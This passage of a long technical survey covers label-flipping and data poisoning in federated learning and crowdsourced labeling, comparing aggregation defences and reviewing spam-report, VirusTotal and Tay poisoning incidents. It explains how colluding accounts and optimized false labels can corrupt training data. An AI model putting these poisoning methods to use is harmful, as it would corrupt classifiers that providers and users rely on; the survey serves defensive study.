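- Krum compares whole updates and adopts the one closest to most of the others. Multi-Krum selects several such updates and averages them.
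- Norm-bounding shrinks any update longer than a set limit, then averages.

All but the last work by discarding information, which is a problem when honest clients have different data. Suppose ten clients each hold one handwritten digit, and a certain stroke occurs only in 3s. At the start of training, the network gives each digit a probability of 10%. For the weight from this stroke to the output "3", the client with the 3s sends a gradient of −0.9 and the other nine send zero. The average is −0.09, so the network begins to learn the stroke. The median and the trimmed mean are both zero, because they discard the gradient from the only client with 3s.

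Robust aggregation can greatly reduce accuracy even without an attacker. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared aggregation rules on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients whose data differed. Plain averaging reached 86.6% accuracy, Multi-Krum 86.2%, the median 84.2% and Krum 46.9%.

### One hostile client in a thousand

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that most of this research assumes unrealistic attackers. Researchers have assumed that up to 25% of clients are hostile, which would mean 250 million phones for an app with a billion installations. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.1% of clients a realistic upper limit for attackers who only corrupt data, and 0.01% for those who break into the device and write the update themselves.

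The simulations used 1,000 to 34,000 clients, with 25 to 50 picked per round. The label-flipping attacker knew the aggregation rule and adjusted the amount of flipped data to get past it. Against plain averaging, the attacker used as much flipped data as possible and added noisy copies of the inputs, so the attack went slightly beyond label flipping. When 0.1% of clients were hostile, accuracy under plain averaging fell from 86.6% to 85.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.4% to 85.3% on Purchase, a set of shopping records. For FEMNIST, a set of handwriting sorted by writer, the paper gives the loss as two points in its introduction and about five in its results section. With norm-bounding, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, the loss was at most one point on all three datasets.

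At this rate, a round with 50 clients has only a 5% chance of including a hostile one. In the other rounds, honest clients can repair the damage, which fits the quick recovery that Tolpegin and colleagues saw. In the FEMNIST attack, each hostile client also had up to 20,000 flipped examples, while an average honest client had about 20 examples. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that capping the data each client may contribute was an effective defence by itself.

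These results measure overall accuracy, which can stay high even when the model fails on a whole class, especially in FEMNIST with its 62 classes. The 0.1% limit is a judgment based on earlier surveys and talks with experts, and it assumes that the provider already keeps out fake accounts. That is a strong assumption for a service like a spam filter, where anyone can open an account.

### When plain averaging does better

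In *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) defend plain averaging even when 10% or more of the clients are hostile. They compare ξ, the largest distance between any honest client's gradient and the honest average, with A, the largest distance between a hostile client's gradient and that same average.

By the formula above, hostile clients can move the plain average by at most hA. Plain averaging fails against an attacker who writes his own updates, because he can make A as large as he likes, but a label flipper can't do this because p − y always lies between −1 and 1. Peng and colleagues prove a limit on A for softmax regression, a linear classifier for several classes, when the inputs are non-negative, as pixel values are. The limit holds for any set of flipped labels, whether random or chosen by the attacker.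 For neural networks, they measured A under two attacks and found that it stayed bounded.

A robust rule has an error of at most ρξ, where ρ depends on the rule. Since a rule has to work whichever clients are honest, ρ can't be smaller than h/(1 − 2h) for h up to one third. With 10% hostile clients this minimum is 0.125, so even the best possible robust rule has a weaker guarantee than plain averaging when A is below 1.25ξ. The proven value of ρ for the trimmed mean is 1.125 with nine honest clients and a large model.

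The condition is that honest clients differ from each other about as much as hostile clients differ from honest ones. This holds if each honest client has examples of only one class. If all clients have similar data, ξ is close to zero and the robust rules have the better guarantee.

Peng and colleagues also prove a lower limit for every method that treats clients alike. The proof resembles the newsletter argument because a hostile client may send exactly what an unusual honest client would send. When A is no larger than ξ, plain averaging matches this limit up to a constant factor. That factor could still matter in practice. The theorems also limit only the size of the honest clients' average gradient, so they give little information about recall for a particular class.

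In their experiments, one of ten clients was hostile and relabeled each digit d as 9 − d. The table shows test accuracy in percent for a small network on MNIST. A lower β means the clients' mixes of digits differ more. FABA is another rule that removes outlying updates, and LFighter is the defence by Jebreel and colleagues.

| β | Hostile client's labels flipped | Plain average | Trimmed mean | FABA | LFighter |
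|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | all | 94.2 | 93.7 | 94.2 | 94.4 |
| 0.1 | all | 83.3 | 80.5 | 94.3 | 94.5 |
| 0.03 | all | 83.1 | 75.1 | 74.4 | 94.0 |
| 0.01 | none | 94.6 | 80.1 | 86.8 | 86.8 |
| 0.01 | all | 85.1 | 72.6 | 77.3 | 81.6 |

Plain averaging does best in the last two rows, but calling it "more robust" is misleading. At β = 0.01, the flips lower its accuracy by 9.5 points, as much as they lower FABA's and more than they lower the trimmed mean's or LFighter's. It still finishes ahead because it was 8 to 14 points more accurate before the attack. Misclassifying every example of one of the ten digits would also lower accuracy by about 9.5 points. If the hostile client held nearly all the examples of one digit, no aggregation rule could have recovered their labels.

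The case for plain averaging is strongest when client data differ so much that a robust rule mistakes honest clients for attackers. When the data differ moderately, plain averaging can do much worse than a robust rule, as the row for β = 0.1 shows. It also does not protect the network of Tolpegin and colleagues, whose clients all had similar data.

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi found that optimized flips get past the median and trimmed mean. That supports part of this argument, but it doesn't show that plain averaging would have done better.

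### Defences built for label flips

LFighter uses only the gradients of the last layer. As training goes on, honest and hostile clients agree on most classes, so the gradients for those classes shrink, but the clients keep disagreeing about the source and target classes. The server finds the two outputs with the most disagreement, groups the clients into two clusters by their gradients for those outputs, and discards the cluster it judges hostile. Using only two outputs keeps millions of other weights from obscuring the difference between the clients. The method assumes that the attackers share one source class and one target class. It also assumes that they make up at most half of the clients that have the source class, except when each client holds only one class.

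LFighter's clustering can reduce accuracy. At β = 0.03, accuracy was 94.0% when the hostile client flipped all its labels, but only 85.2% when it flipped none. With no real attacker to remove, the defence probably discarded an honest client with unusual data. Accuracy was 83.1% when the hostile client flipped 80% of its labels, so an attacker may do more damage by flipping fewer than all its labels.

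*AntiFLipper* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) has each client test the shared model on its own labels and report only the accuracy. This accuracy should be low for a client with flipped labels. The server reduces the weight of clients whose accuracy is below average and excludes a client after its weight has fallen below a threshold six times.

In the test, 40% of the clients were hostile, and all of them swapped the labels of the same five pairs of classes. The accuracies below are averages over all training rounds, from runs in which the clients had similar data.

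| Method | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Server time per CIFAR-10 round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 51.9% | 47.2% | 51 ms |
| Median | 96.1% | 63.9% | 660 ms |
| Multi-Krum | 97.5% | 32.9% | 687 ms |
| PCA method of Tolpegin and colleagues | 97.5% | 70.3% | 355 ms |
| LFighter | 97.5% | 70.0% | 468 ms |
| AntiFLipper | 97.1% | 70.1% | 48 ms |

AntiFLipper is about as accurate as LFighter, so its advantage is speed. FoolsGold, a defence that treats clients as suspect when their updates resemble each other, reached only 0.36% accuracy on MNIST. Guessing would give about 10%, so the network must have learned the swapped labels. Plain averaging also did badly when the clients' data differed mildly, reaching 54.0% on MNIST against AntiFLipper's 96.8%. Peng and colleagues' condition requires much larger differences between clients' data.

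The reported accuracy is the weak point, because a client willing to mislabel its data could also report a false number. Rahman and colleagues assume that protected software on the device prevents this. They acknowledge that attackers who flip only some labels, or coordinate to stay near the threshold, might escape detection.

*GShield* (Sameera K. M., Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence in which the server records how similar the last-layer gradients are during 5 to 15 early rounds, then rejects updates that fall outside the usual range. The simulations used 50 clients with differing data, 5% to 25% of them hostile. On CIC-Darknet2020, a network traffic dataset, with five early rounds and 25% hostile clients, recall for the source class was 76.8% with GShield and below 0.3% with Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and FLAME, a defence that clusters updates and adds noise.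 On Fashion-MNIST the gap was much smaller, at 92.3% against 80.5% to 88.8%, although the paper's text reports an improvement of about 412%.

Some of the traffic results look erratic. Raising the share of hostile clients from 5% to 10% increased the trimmed mean's recall from 14.6% to 76.0%, and the tables give no margins of error. The comparison also leaves out plain averaging, which Peng and colleagues would recommend when clients differ enough. GShield assumes that the early rounds contain no attackers, so an attacker who joins at the start can help define what counts as normal.

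AntiFLipper and GShield have not been tested against attackers who adapt to them, and Sameera K. M. and colleagues leave such attackers to future work. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested adaptive attacks only against the older rules. An adaptive attacker could try to evade LFighter by spreading label flips over many pairs of classes, so that no two outputs stand out.

### Shares, schedules and invented clients

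The right share of malicious clients to simulate, such as 0.1% or 10%, depends on the size of the service. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the price of a phone at about $25, so $25,000 buys about 1,000 phones. That is 0.1% of the clients in a service with a million, but 10% in one with 10,000. The cost may be far lower if an attacker needs only an account.

Hostile clients can also make up a different share of participants than of registered clients. Gboard, for example, trains only on phones that are charging and on Wi-Fi. If honest phones are available a tenth of the time and hostile ones are always available, a hostile share of 0.1% of registered clients becomes about 1% of the clients the server can pick. In simulations, these rates are assumptions, and none of the studies above measured them in a running service.

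The division of data among clients is usually artificial as well. Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, point out that most of the benchmark datasets were not made for federated learning, so researchers have to divide them themselves, and that results on MNIST can look better than results on harder images. A random division by class, like the one controlled by β, varies how many 3s each client has but does not group the 3s by writer. FEMNIST, by contrast, keeps each writer's digits and letters together. The argument over plain averaging depends on how much honest clients differ, so the way a researcher divides the data can determine which aggregation rule performs best.

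A provider could measure these differences from the updates it receives, but it couldn't easily tell how much of the variation came from attackers.

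## Studies of careless and hostile annotators

Developers who pay people to label data have records of how real annotators behave, while researchers invent the hostile clients in federated simulations. Much of the paid labeling goes through crowdsourcing platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where anonymous workers earn a few cents per task. The work is tedious, so even people who try make errors, and some workers, called spammers, answer without looking at the item. A spammer's answers carry no information about the true label, whereas a hostile annotator gives wrong answers on purpose.

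Developers often ask several people to label each item and combine their answers into one training label. An attacker who wants to flip that label has to change the combined result.

### Majority voting

Suppose five annotators label a photograph "cat" or "dog". Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least three of them are, which has a probability of

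0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 94.2%.

If two of the five annotators guess at random, the majority vote's accuracy falls to 82.4%. If those two always answer wrongly, the majority is right only when the other three are all right, which happens 51.2% of the time.

A developer who knew everyone's error rate could do better, as the table shows.

| Two of the five annotators | Majority vote | With known error rates |
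|---|---|---|
| Are 80% accurate, like the rest | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| Guess at random | 82.4% | 89.6% |
| Are wrong 80% of the time | 65.4% | 94.2% |
| Are always wrong | 51.2% | 100% |

The developer would ignore the guessers, leaving three useful answers, and reverse the answers of anyone who is usually wrong. A reliably wrong annotator is therefore as useful as a reliably right one, but only if the developer can identify the wrong one.

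### Estimating error rates without the true labels

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate these error rates without knowing the true labels. They applied the method to patient records. The model gives each annotator a confusion matrix, which lists the probability of each answer for each true class. It is the same kind of table as the noise matrix in loss correction, but each annotator has a separate one.

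The developer usually starts from the majority vote and then alternates between two steps:

1. Use the current probabilities of the true labels to estimate each annotator's confusion matrix.
2. Use the confusion matrices to recalculate the probabilities of the true labels.

Suppose three photographs currently have probabilities of 90%, 80% and 30% of showing a cat, and an annotator answers "cat", "cat" and "dog". The expected number of cats is 2.0, and she recognized 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 of them, or 85%. The expected number of dogs is 1.0, and she recognized 0.7 of them, or 70%. In the next step, her answer "cat" multiplies the odds of a cat by 0.85/0.30, or about 2.8.

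For an annotator who is right only 20% of the time on both classes, the same factor is 0.2/0.8 = 1/4. The answer "cat" makes a dog more likely, so the method automatically inverts this person's answers. For a spammer who answers "cat" 60% of the time whatever the photograph shows, the factor is 0.6/0.6 = 1, so the answer doesn't change the estimate.

Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, turn this into a score. If an annotator recognizes a share α of the cats and a share β of the dogs, the score is

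(α + β − 1)².

It is 0 for a spammer, 0.36 for someone who is 80% accurate on both classes, and 1 for someone who is always right or always wrong. Before squaring, it is the same quantity, 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋, by which loss correction divides. With C classes, the score compares the rows of the confusion matrix, where α_ck is the probability of answering k when the true class is c:

Σ_{c<c′} Σ_k (α_ck − α_c′k)² / (C(C − 1)).

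If all the rows are the same, the answers don't depend on the true class and the score is zero. Accuracy is a poor substitute for this score because, if 90% of the photographs show dogs, someone who always answers "dog" is 90% accurate but scores zero. Raykar and Yu also built an algorithm that removes spammers while estimating the labels. In their tests, it was at least as accurate as earlier methods and used far fewer annotators.

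The Dawid-Skene model assumes that annotators err independently given the true label, and that each annotator's error rate is the same for every item in a class. Reversing every true label and replacing every accuracy p with 1 − p would fit the answers equally well, so the answers alone don't determine which version is right. Starting from the majority vote normally selects the right one. If the majority is wrong on most items, however, the method will treat the hostile annotators as accurate and invert the honest annotators' answers.

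### A method with an error guarantee

The result of this alternating procedure can depend heavily on where it starts. Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, propose a method for two classes that avoids this problem and has a proven error bound. The developer assigns items at random, so that each item gets ℓ answers and each annotator labels r items. With answers A of +1 or −1, the method passes numbers, called messages, back and forth between items and annotators:

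x(i→j) = Σ A(i, j′) y(j′→i), summed over the other annotators j′ of item i

y(j→i) = Σ A(i′, j) x(i′→j), summed over the other items i′ of annotator j

Here x measures the evidence that an item is positive, and y measures how much to trust an annotator. Annotators gain trust when their answers match the evidence from others, and their answers count for more as a result. Each sum leaves out the recipient so that an answer isn't counted as evidence for itself. The final label is the sign of the sum of the item's answers, weighted by trust.

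The guarantee depends on q, the average of (2p − 1)² over the crowd, where p is a person's accuracy. If some people are always right and the rest guess, q is the share who are always right. With unlimited items and enough rounds, the average error is at most exp(−ℓq/(2σ²)), where ℓ is the number of answers per item and σ² is slightly above 3 if each annotator labels many items. For q = 0.3 and r = 30 items per annotator, the bound is 24% with 30 answers per item and 0.8% with 100. The bound is loose. If the crowd consists of guessers and perfect annotators with this q, a plain majority vote of 30 would be wrong on only about 4% of items.

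The result is more useful for showing how the required number of answers grows. To reach an error of ε, the method needs a number of answers per item proportional to (1/q) ln(1/ε), and Karger and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Suppose 10% of annotators are always right and the rest guess. Majority voting needs about 400 answers per item to bring the error down to 2%, whereas a developer who knew which annotators were always right would need about 30.

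The method can identify reliable annotators only when (ℓ − 1)(r − 1)q² exceeds 1. Below this threshold, it does no better than majority voting. In the example with 30 answers per item, each person has to label at least five items. The proof also assumes that annotators are right more than half the time on average, and that each person is equally accurate on every item. Attackers who choose which items to lie about violate the second assumption.

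### Accounts that work together

An attacker with several accounts can make them all give the same answers. *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2017) proves how few accounts can be enough to corrupt the labels. Suppose five honest annotators label each item and never make a mistake. If six hostile accounts give the same wrong answer on every item, majority voting gets every label wrong, and so does the Dawid-Skene method if it starts from the majority vote. This holds even with thousands of honest annotators in total, because the hostile accounts only have to outnumber the five who label each item. A platform that assigns items at random and limits how many each account may label would force the attacker to open many more accounts.

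Jagabathula and colleagues try to find such accounts by penalizing disagreement. Each item with conflicting answers produces one penalty for each side. Their "soft" method splits each penalty equally among the people on that side, so a lone dissenter receives all of it. Colluders can exploit this. Suppose five accounts lie about the same 100 items, and 60 honest people each label five of them, which gives three honest answers per item. A colluder's average penalty is 1/5 and an honest person's is 1/3, so the honest people look more suspicious.

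The "hard" method assigns each penalty to just one person on that side, choosing people so that the penalties are spread as evenly as possible. The colluders' 100 penalties now fall on five accounts, 20 each, while the honest annotators receive one or two each. For each item, the developer adopts the answer whose penalized annotator has fewer penalties in total.

Some damage is unavoidable because the attacker can pick a group of honest people and give the opposite answers on the same items, leaving nothing in the data to distinguish the two groups. With five honest answers per item, 100 hostile accounts can corrupt at least 10 labels this way in the worst case, whatever method the developer uses. Jagabathula and colleagues prove that the hard method keeps the damage within a constant factor of the unavoidable minimum if honest annotators make no mistakes and some further conditions hold.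 These guarantees cover any pattern of hostile answers, whatever the attacker's motives.

On five real datasets, removing up to ten annotators with the hard method raised the accuracy of majority voting by 0.5 to 6.2 percentage points. However, these figures use the best number of removals for each dataset, which a developer couldn't know without the true labels.

### When most annotators are hostile

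The penalty methods assume that most annotators are honest. *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* describes an algorithm that can estimate error rates even if almost half the annotators collude perfectly, provided the others err independently and at a fixed rate. If honest annotators are in the minority, the answers alone aren't enough to estimate error rates, because the colluders can imitate an honest crowd that holds different opinions.

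*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) solves this by having the developer rate a few random items. Suppose 40% of annotators are honest and roughly agree on which items are good. At most two separate blocs of that size can exist, and the developer can tell which one is honest by comparing each bloc's ratings with their own.

Two annotators seldom rate the same items, so the method can't compare them directly. It fills in the missing ratings by looking for a table in which many rows are alike, then keeps the rows that best match the developer's ratings. The proof assumes that honest annotators err independently and broadly agree with the developer. The developer rates items only after everyone else has finished, so the colluders can't adjust their answers to those ratings.

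The goal is to choose a share β of the items whose average quality is, with 99% probability, at most ε below that of the true best share β. If a share α of the annotators is honest, the developer must make a number of ratings proportional to ln(1/(αβε))/(βε²), and each annotator a number proportional to 1/(βα³ε⁴). Neither number grows with the dataset, as long as the number of annotators grows along with it. For α = 40%, β = 50% and ε = 10%, these expressions come to about 800 and 300,000, before multiplying by constants that the theorem doesn't specify. The developer's workload looks feasible, but the annotators' does not. Steinhardt and colleagues acknowledge that the number of ratings required from each annotator is probably higher than necessary.

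### Liars who are usually right

Annotators who answer most items correctly and lie about a few are harder to deal with than those who lie about everything, whose answers are easy to invert. Suppose the Dawid-Skene method rates three honest annotators as 80% accurate and two colluders, who lie about one item in ten, as 90% accurate. It weights each answer by the logarithm of its odds of being right, which is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 for an honest annotator and ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 for a colluder. On a targeted item, the two lies outweigh three correct answers by 4.39 to 4.16, so the method chooses the wrong label, whereas majority voting would have chosen the right one.

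Miao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Attack under Disguise*, calculate which false answers work best for an attacker. Like attacks on an SVM, this is a bilevel problem, but here the developer responds by rerunning the Dawid-Skene method. The attacker maximizes the number of changed labels plus a bonus for the estimated reliability of his own accounts. He alternates between running the method and adjusting his answers by gradient ascent, treating each answer as a number between 0 and 1 until the end. The main version of the attack assumes that he sees every honest answer.

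The researchers added answers from simulated attackers to real annotators' answers. When 27% of the annotators were hostile, the attack changed nearly half the labels in a dataset where people judged whether smiles were genuine, but at most about 2% in a dataset on the sentiment of tweets. The smile data had about 8 honest answers per item and the tweets had 20, which may explain part of the difference. In the smile data, two accounts that gave 250 answers each changed over 213 labels, more than 10% of the total. Attackers who answered at random, or who always contradicted the estimated label, had little effect.

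The gap resembles the one between random and chosen flips, and it makes it hard to give a single tolerable share of hostile annotators. In another simulation, *Confident in the Crowd* (2021), two model-based methods kept their accuracy until about 35% of the workers were hostile. A weighted majority vote did worse than a plain one once about 30% were hostile.

Miao and colleagues count changes from the labels before the attack, not from the true labels. Judging smiles is difficult, so some of the changes may have corrected errors. The researchers also didn't train a classifier on the altered labels. The easiest labels to change are those on which honest annotators are almost evenly split, and these items are probably ambiguous. Flips near the decision boundary harmed SVMs less than random flips did, so these changes might do less damage than the same number of random flips.

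They argue that the filters of Jagabathula and colleagues would miss their attackers, who often agree with the majority, but they did not test this. As in all such simulations, the researchers built in the hostility themselves, so the results show what hostile annotators could do but don't indicate how many there are.

### What real annotators did

Jagabathula and colleagues examined the annotators their methods had removed from five real datasets with 760 annotators in total. Of those removed, 22 had given answers essentially unrelated to the true labels (α + β within 0.05 of 1). Seven of the 22 were among the 76 annotators of a dataset on the order of events, and only one was among the 66 who labeled tweets. The true number of such spammers may be higher, because this count includes only removed annotators.

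Some of the removed annotators had given nearly everything the same label. In a dataset of documents labeled for relevance to a topic, two people marked every document as relevant. Since 83% of the documents were relevant, this was an easy way to be right most of the time. Four people who labeled tweets were accurate on one class but not the other, possibly because they had a different idea of what counts as positive.

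*Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (2020) lists annotator error rates for 14 real datasets. The average error rate ranged from 11% to 51% across datasets. In five datasets, at least one person was wrong every time, but each of those datasets includes people who gave only one answer, so a 100% error rate may reflect a single mistake. The two-class Bird dataset gives stronger evidence of someone doing worse than guessing. In it, 39 people each labeled the same 108 items, and the worst was wrong on 68%. If all 39 had guessed, the chance of anyone doing so badly would be below 1%. This person probably could tell many of the items apart but swapped the labels. An error rate well above guessing doesn't establish intent, because someone who confused the two classes could leave the same record as someone who lied.

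Errors may also come from the items being labeled. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 crowd workers in the United States repeated text-labeling tasks from 14 published papers, with copying and pasting disabled. They disagreed more on ambiguous texts, as would be expected if they were making an effort. But they consistently agreed less with the papers' human coders than language models did, even on the more reliable tasks.

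Many developers mix in test questions with known answers to catch careless workers. If workers must get at least 8 of 10 two-class questions right, about 5% of those who guess will pass, and 32% of those who are 80% accurate will fail. A longer test separates the groups better but costs more. Workers may stop trying after an entrance test, and Jagabathula and colleagues describe a strategy of answering the first few items accurately and the rest at random. Raykar and Yu describe hidden test questions but don't measure how much they improve the labels. Failing such questions shows that a person's answers are poor but doesn't show the reason.

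### Annotators who use language models

Crowd workers can now ask a language model for the answer. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of workers did so when summarizing texts. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers, and 44 of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowds reported seeing such use. The most common signs were a style typical of AI and unusually fast work. Both studies concern written text, so they don't establish how many workers copy labels, and a label such as "cat" has no writing style that could reveal copying.

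Copying a model can make the combined labels less accurate even if the model is as accurate as the annotators. Suppose three of five annotators copy the same model, which is right 80% of the time. They always form a majority, so the combined label is also right 80% of the time, compared with 94.2% if all five worked independently. If only two copy it, the combined label is right 89.6% of the time, the same as with three independent annotators. Using different models may not restore independence, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share errors, especially the more accurate ones and those from the same developer.

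Shared errors also violate the Dawid-Skene model's assumption that annotators err independently. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example with three annotators, two of whom share mistakes. Assuming independence leads to the wrong label even when the developer knows each annotator's exact error rates, because the two matching answers count as separate evidence. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested the Dawid-Skene method with nine language models as annotators, rather than people copying models' answers. The method reached 70.7% accuracy on one language task, compared with 72.0% for majority voting, and did about as well as majority voting or slightly better on three other tasks.

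Annotators can pick up a model's errors without cheating. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment with 410 annotators, some of whom were shown a model's suggested labels. The suggestions didn't make annotators faster, but made them more confident and moved their labels toward the model's. Because the researchers supplied the suggestions, this shift isn't evidence of dishonesty.

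Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a way to detect labels copied from a language model. The developer has a language model label the items too, then considers only items to which the model gave the same label. Two annotators' score is how often they agree on the same item minus how often their labels match on two different items. Suppose the model labels 100 photographs "cat", but only 70 show cats. Two accurate annotators agree on every photograph, and their labels on different photographs match 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, so they score 1 − 0.58 = 0.42. Two annotators who copy the model label every photograph "cat", so both rates are 100% and they score zero.

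Zhang and colleagues used real human labels from two datasets but simulated the people who copied. Across mixed crowds, their method was the most robust of those they compared. It works best when the developer uses the same model as the copiers. It is meant for people who save effort by copying or guessing on some items, so someone who works out the true answer and then chooses when to report the model's instead may escape detection. The score also can't establish that a particular person copied, because an honest annotator who agreed with the model on every item would score zero too.

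## Reports from deployed systems

Reports of false labels supplied to deployed services come from companies, lawsuits, journalists and incident databases. The reports vary in how well they establish whether the labels were deliberately false, how many there were, and whether they changed the classifier's predictions.

### Spam reported as legitimate

Bursztein (2018) writes in *Attacks against machine learning*, an overview based on his work at Google, that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly report huge amounts of spam as "not spam" to mislead Gmail's filter. He counts at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

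Google receives these reports directly, so this is good evidence that the attacks took place. But Bursztein doesn't say how many reports or accounts there were, or how Google recognized them as malicious. He also doesn't say how many false reports entered the training data, or whether more spam reached users as a result.

Bursztein recommends limiting how much training data can come from a small group of users or IP addresses, for instance by giving each further report from the same user less weight. If a user's kth report had a weight of 1/k, 1,000 reports from one account would count as much as 7.5 reports from separate accounts. He also suggests comparing each new classifier with the old one on the same traffic, and launching the new one only if it correctly classifies a "golden" set of known attacks and normal content. Such a set can reveal a broad decline, but if it contains no messages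 like a particular spammer's, it may miss an attack that helps only him.

Limits on reports per user encourage attackers to spread their reports over many accounts. In June 2010, Microsoft sued Boris Mizhen and others over spam sent to its Hotmail service. Microsoft alleged that the defendants had opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark spam as legitimate by hand (Scarrow, 2010, *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams*). The complaint described up to 200,000 messages a day being moved from junk folders to inboxes, according to Word to the Wise's *Spam lawsuits* (2010). Spread over two million accounts, that would average one false report per account every ten days, so a limit per user would have had little effect.

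These are Microsoft's allegations, not a court's findings. Microsoft had sued Mizhen over spam once before, in 2003, and Virus Bulletin's *Microsoft sues alleged spammer for gaming Hotmail's spam filter* (2010) reports that he settled by agreeing to pay $2 million and stop spamming Hotmail users. Scarrow, a Microsoft manager, wrote that the filter was still working to block spam from the new scheme, but did not say how much got through.

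Attackers can also vote from other people's accounts. In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) studied four months of votes at a large web mail provider, where spammers used bots to vote "not spam" from compromised accounts. They grouped accounts by behavior and identified 1.1 million that may have been compromised, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. If that rate is the share of honest accounts wrongly flagged, a provider with 100 million honest accounts would flag 170,000 of them.

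This is better evidence of scale than the lawsuit, because it comes from the votes themselves. Ramachandran and colleagues describe the harm as letting spammers' IP addresses keep sending for longer, which doesn't translate directly into a classifier's test error.

The spammers in these cases wanted their own mail delivered, so they didn't need an algorithm to choose which labels to falsify. Their false labels were therefore on groups of similar messages, much like the flips on the mailing list. However, the spammers also wrote the messages, so they added new mislabeled examples instead of changing labels on mail the provider already had.

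### Malware labels that spread between companies

Antivirus companies share samples of malicious software and often learn from each other's verdicts. They do this partly through VirusTotal, a website where anyone can upload a file and see many antivirus products' verdicts on it.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a database of attacks on AI systems, includes a case that began when researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual increase in reports of one ransomware family. They found that someone had uploaded many samples of it within a short time. The samples had equivalent text strings, 74% to 98% similar code and the same compile time. MITRE describes the attack in four steps:

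1. The attacker obtained metame, a tool that rewrites a program's code into different variants.
2. He used it to make "mutants" of a sample from a common ransomware family.
3. He uploaded the mutants to VirusTotal.
4. Several antivirus companies began to classify the mutants as that family, although most of them wouldn't run.

MITRE lists the case as a real incident rather than a research exercise, but dates it only to 2020, names no attacker and cites no references. It asserts that the mutants poisoned the data used to recognize this ransomware, but reports no measurements of any model before and after.

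The case also isn't a label flip in the strict sense, because the attacker changed the files and the companies labeled them. Whether the labels were wrong is debatable, since a file that can't run does no harm but its code still comes from the ransomware.

Incident databases can make such evidence look more plentiful than it is. AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), an entry in another database, repeats the same account and credits the same McAfee team, so the two entries count as one report. MITRE also lists the poisoning of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began producing abusive messages in 2016 after Twitter users deliberately fed it offensive language. Those users corrupted its training data through conversations rather than class labels.

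The opposite error, labeling a harmless file malicious, can do direct damage because antivirus software may delete or disable the file on customers' computers. In August 2015, Reuters reported that two former employees had accused the Russian company Kaspersky Lab of causing such errors in rivals' products over a decade. iTnews' *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals* names Microsoft, AVG and Avast among the alleged targets. According to Softpedia's *Kaspersky Lab Accused of Creating Fake Malware to Discredit Competitors*, the alleged method was to insert dangerous-looking code into a legitimate program and submit the result anonymously to VirusTotal, where other companies would find it.

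Kaspersky denied this and said it had been a victim itself. According to Kaspersky Lab (2015), an unknown source uploaded bad files to VirusTotal in 2012 and caused false detections at several companies. Kaspersky's own software misclassified files from Tencent, Mail.ru and the gaming platform Steam, according to the Reuters text in Lincoln Daily News. AVG and Microsoft had also noticed a campaign to create false positives, according to ITPro's *Kaspersky allegations*. The accusation remains disputed, but several companies, including Kaspersky, agree that someone was attacking antivirus labels.

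Antivirus companies also knew how such an attack could work. In 2010, Kaspersky submitted 20 harmless files to VirusTotal in what it called an experiment. The head of Dr.Web, a Russian competitor, told Krebs on Security (2015) that both firms had looked for ways to expose vendors who blindly accepted their rivals' malware intelligence.

When labelers copy each other, one false label can be counted several times. Suppose a company labels a file malicious if at least four other products do. If an attacker gets one product to flag a harmless file and three more copy its verdict, the file reaches the threshold although only one product has analyzed it. The same problem occurs when several annotators copy their labels from the same language model.

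### A detector trained on its opponents' records

In some systems, the people a classifier is meant to catch also supply its labels. *Man vs. Machine* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2014) studied two Chinese websites, ZhuBaJie and SanDaHa, where customers paid people to spread messages or follow accounts on the social network Weibo. Both sites publicly listed who had done each job. The researchers collected 20,416 campaigns with about a million tasks and identified 28,947 worker accounts that were still active. They trained classifiers to tell these accounts from ordinary users' accounts, and a random forest reached 95% accuracy.

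All the "worker" labels came from the websites' own records, so the site operators could have corrupted them by listing ordinary users as workers. The study used real campaigns and accounts, but the researchers only simulated this attack.

In the simulation, the training set had 14,000 accounts labeled "worker" and 14,000 labeled "normal". The researchers replaced some of the workers with randomly chosen ordinary users and tested the classifiers on 28,000 other accounts. As the number of mislabeled users approached the number of real workers, the share of ordinary users wrongly flagged rose by up to five percentage points for an SVM with a polynomial kernel and by more than ten for a random forest. When the two numbers are equal, half of the "worker" labels and a quarter of all labels are false.

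Selecting the false workers did more damage than drawing them at random. When the simulated operator added only users whose posts often received comments, or only users with fewer than 150 followers, error rates rose, in some cases by 20 points or more. The operator only had to guess which features the detector uses and did not have to search over sets of flips.

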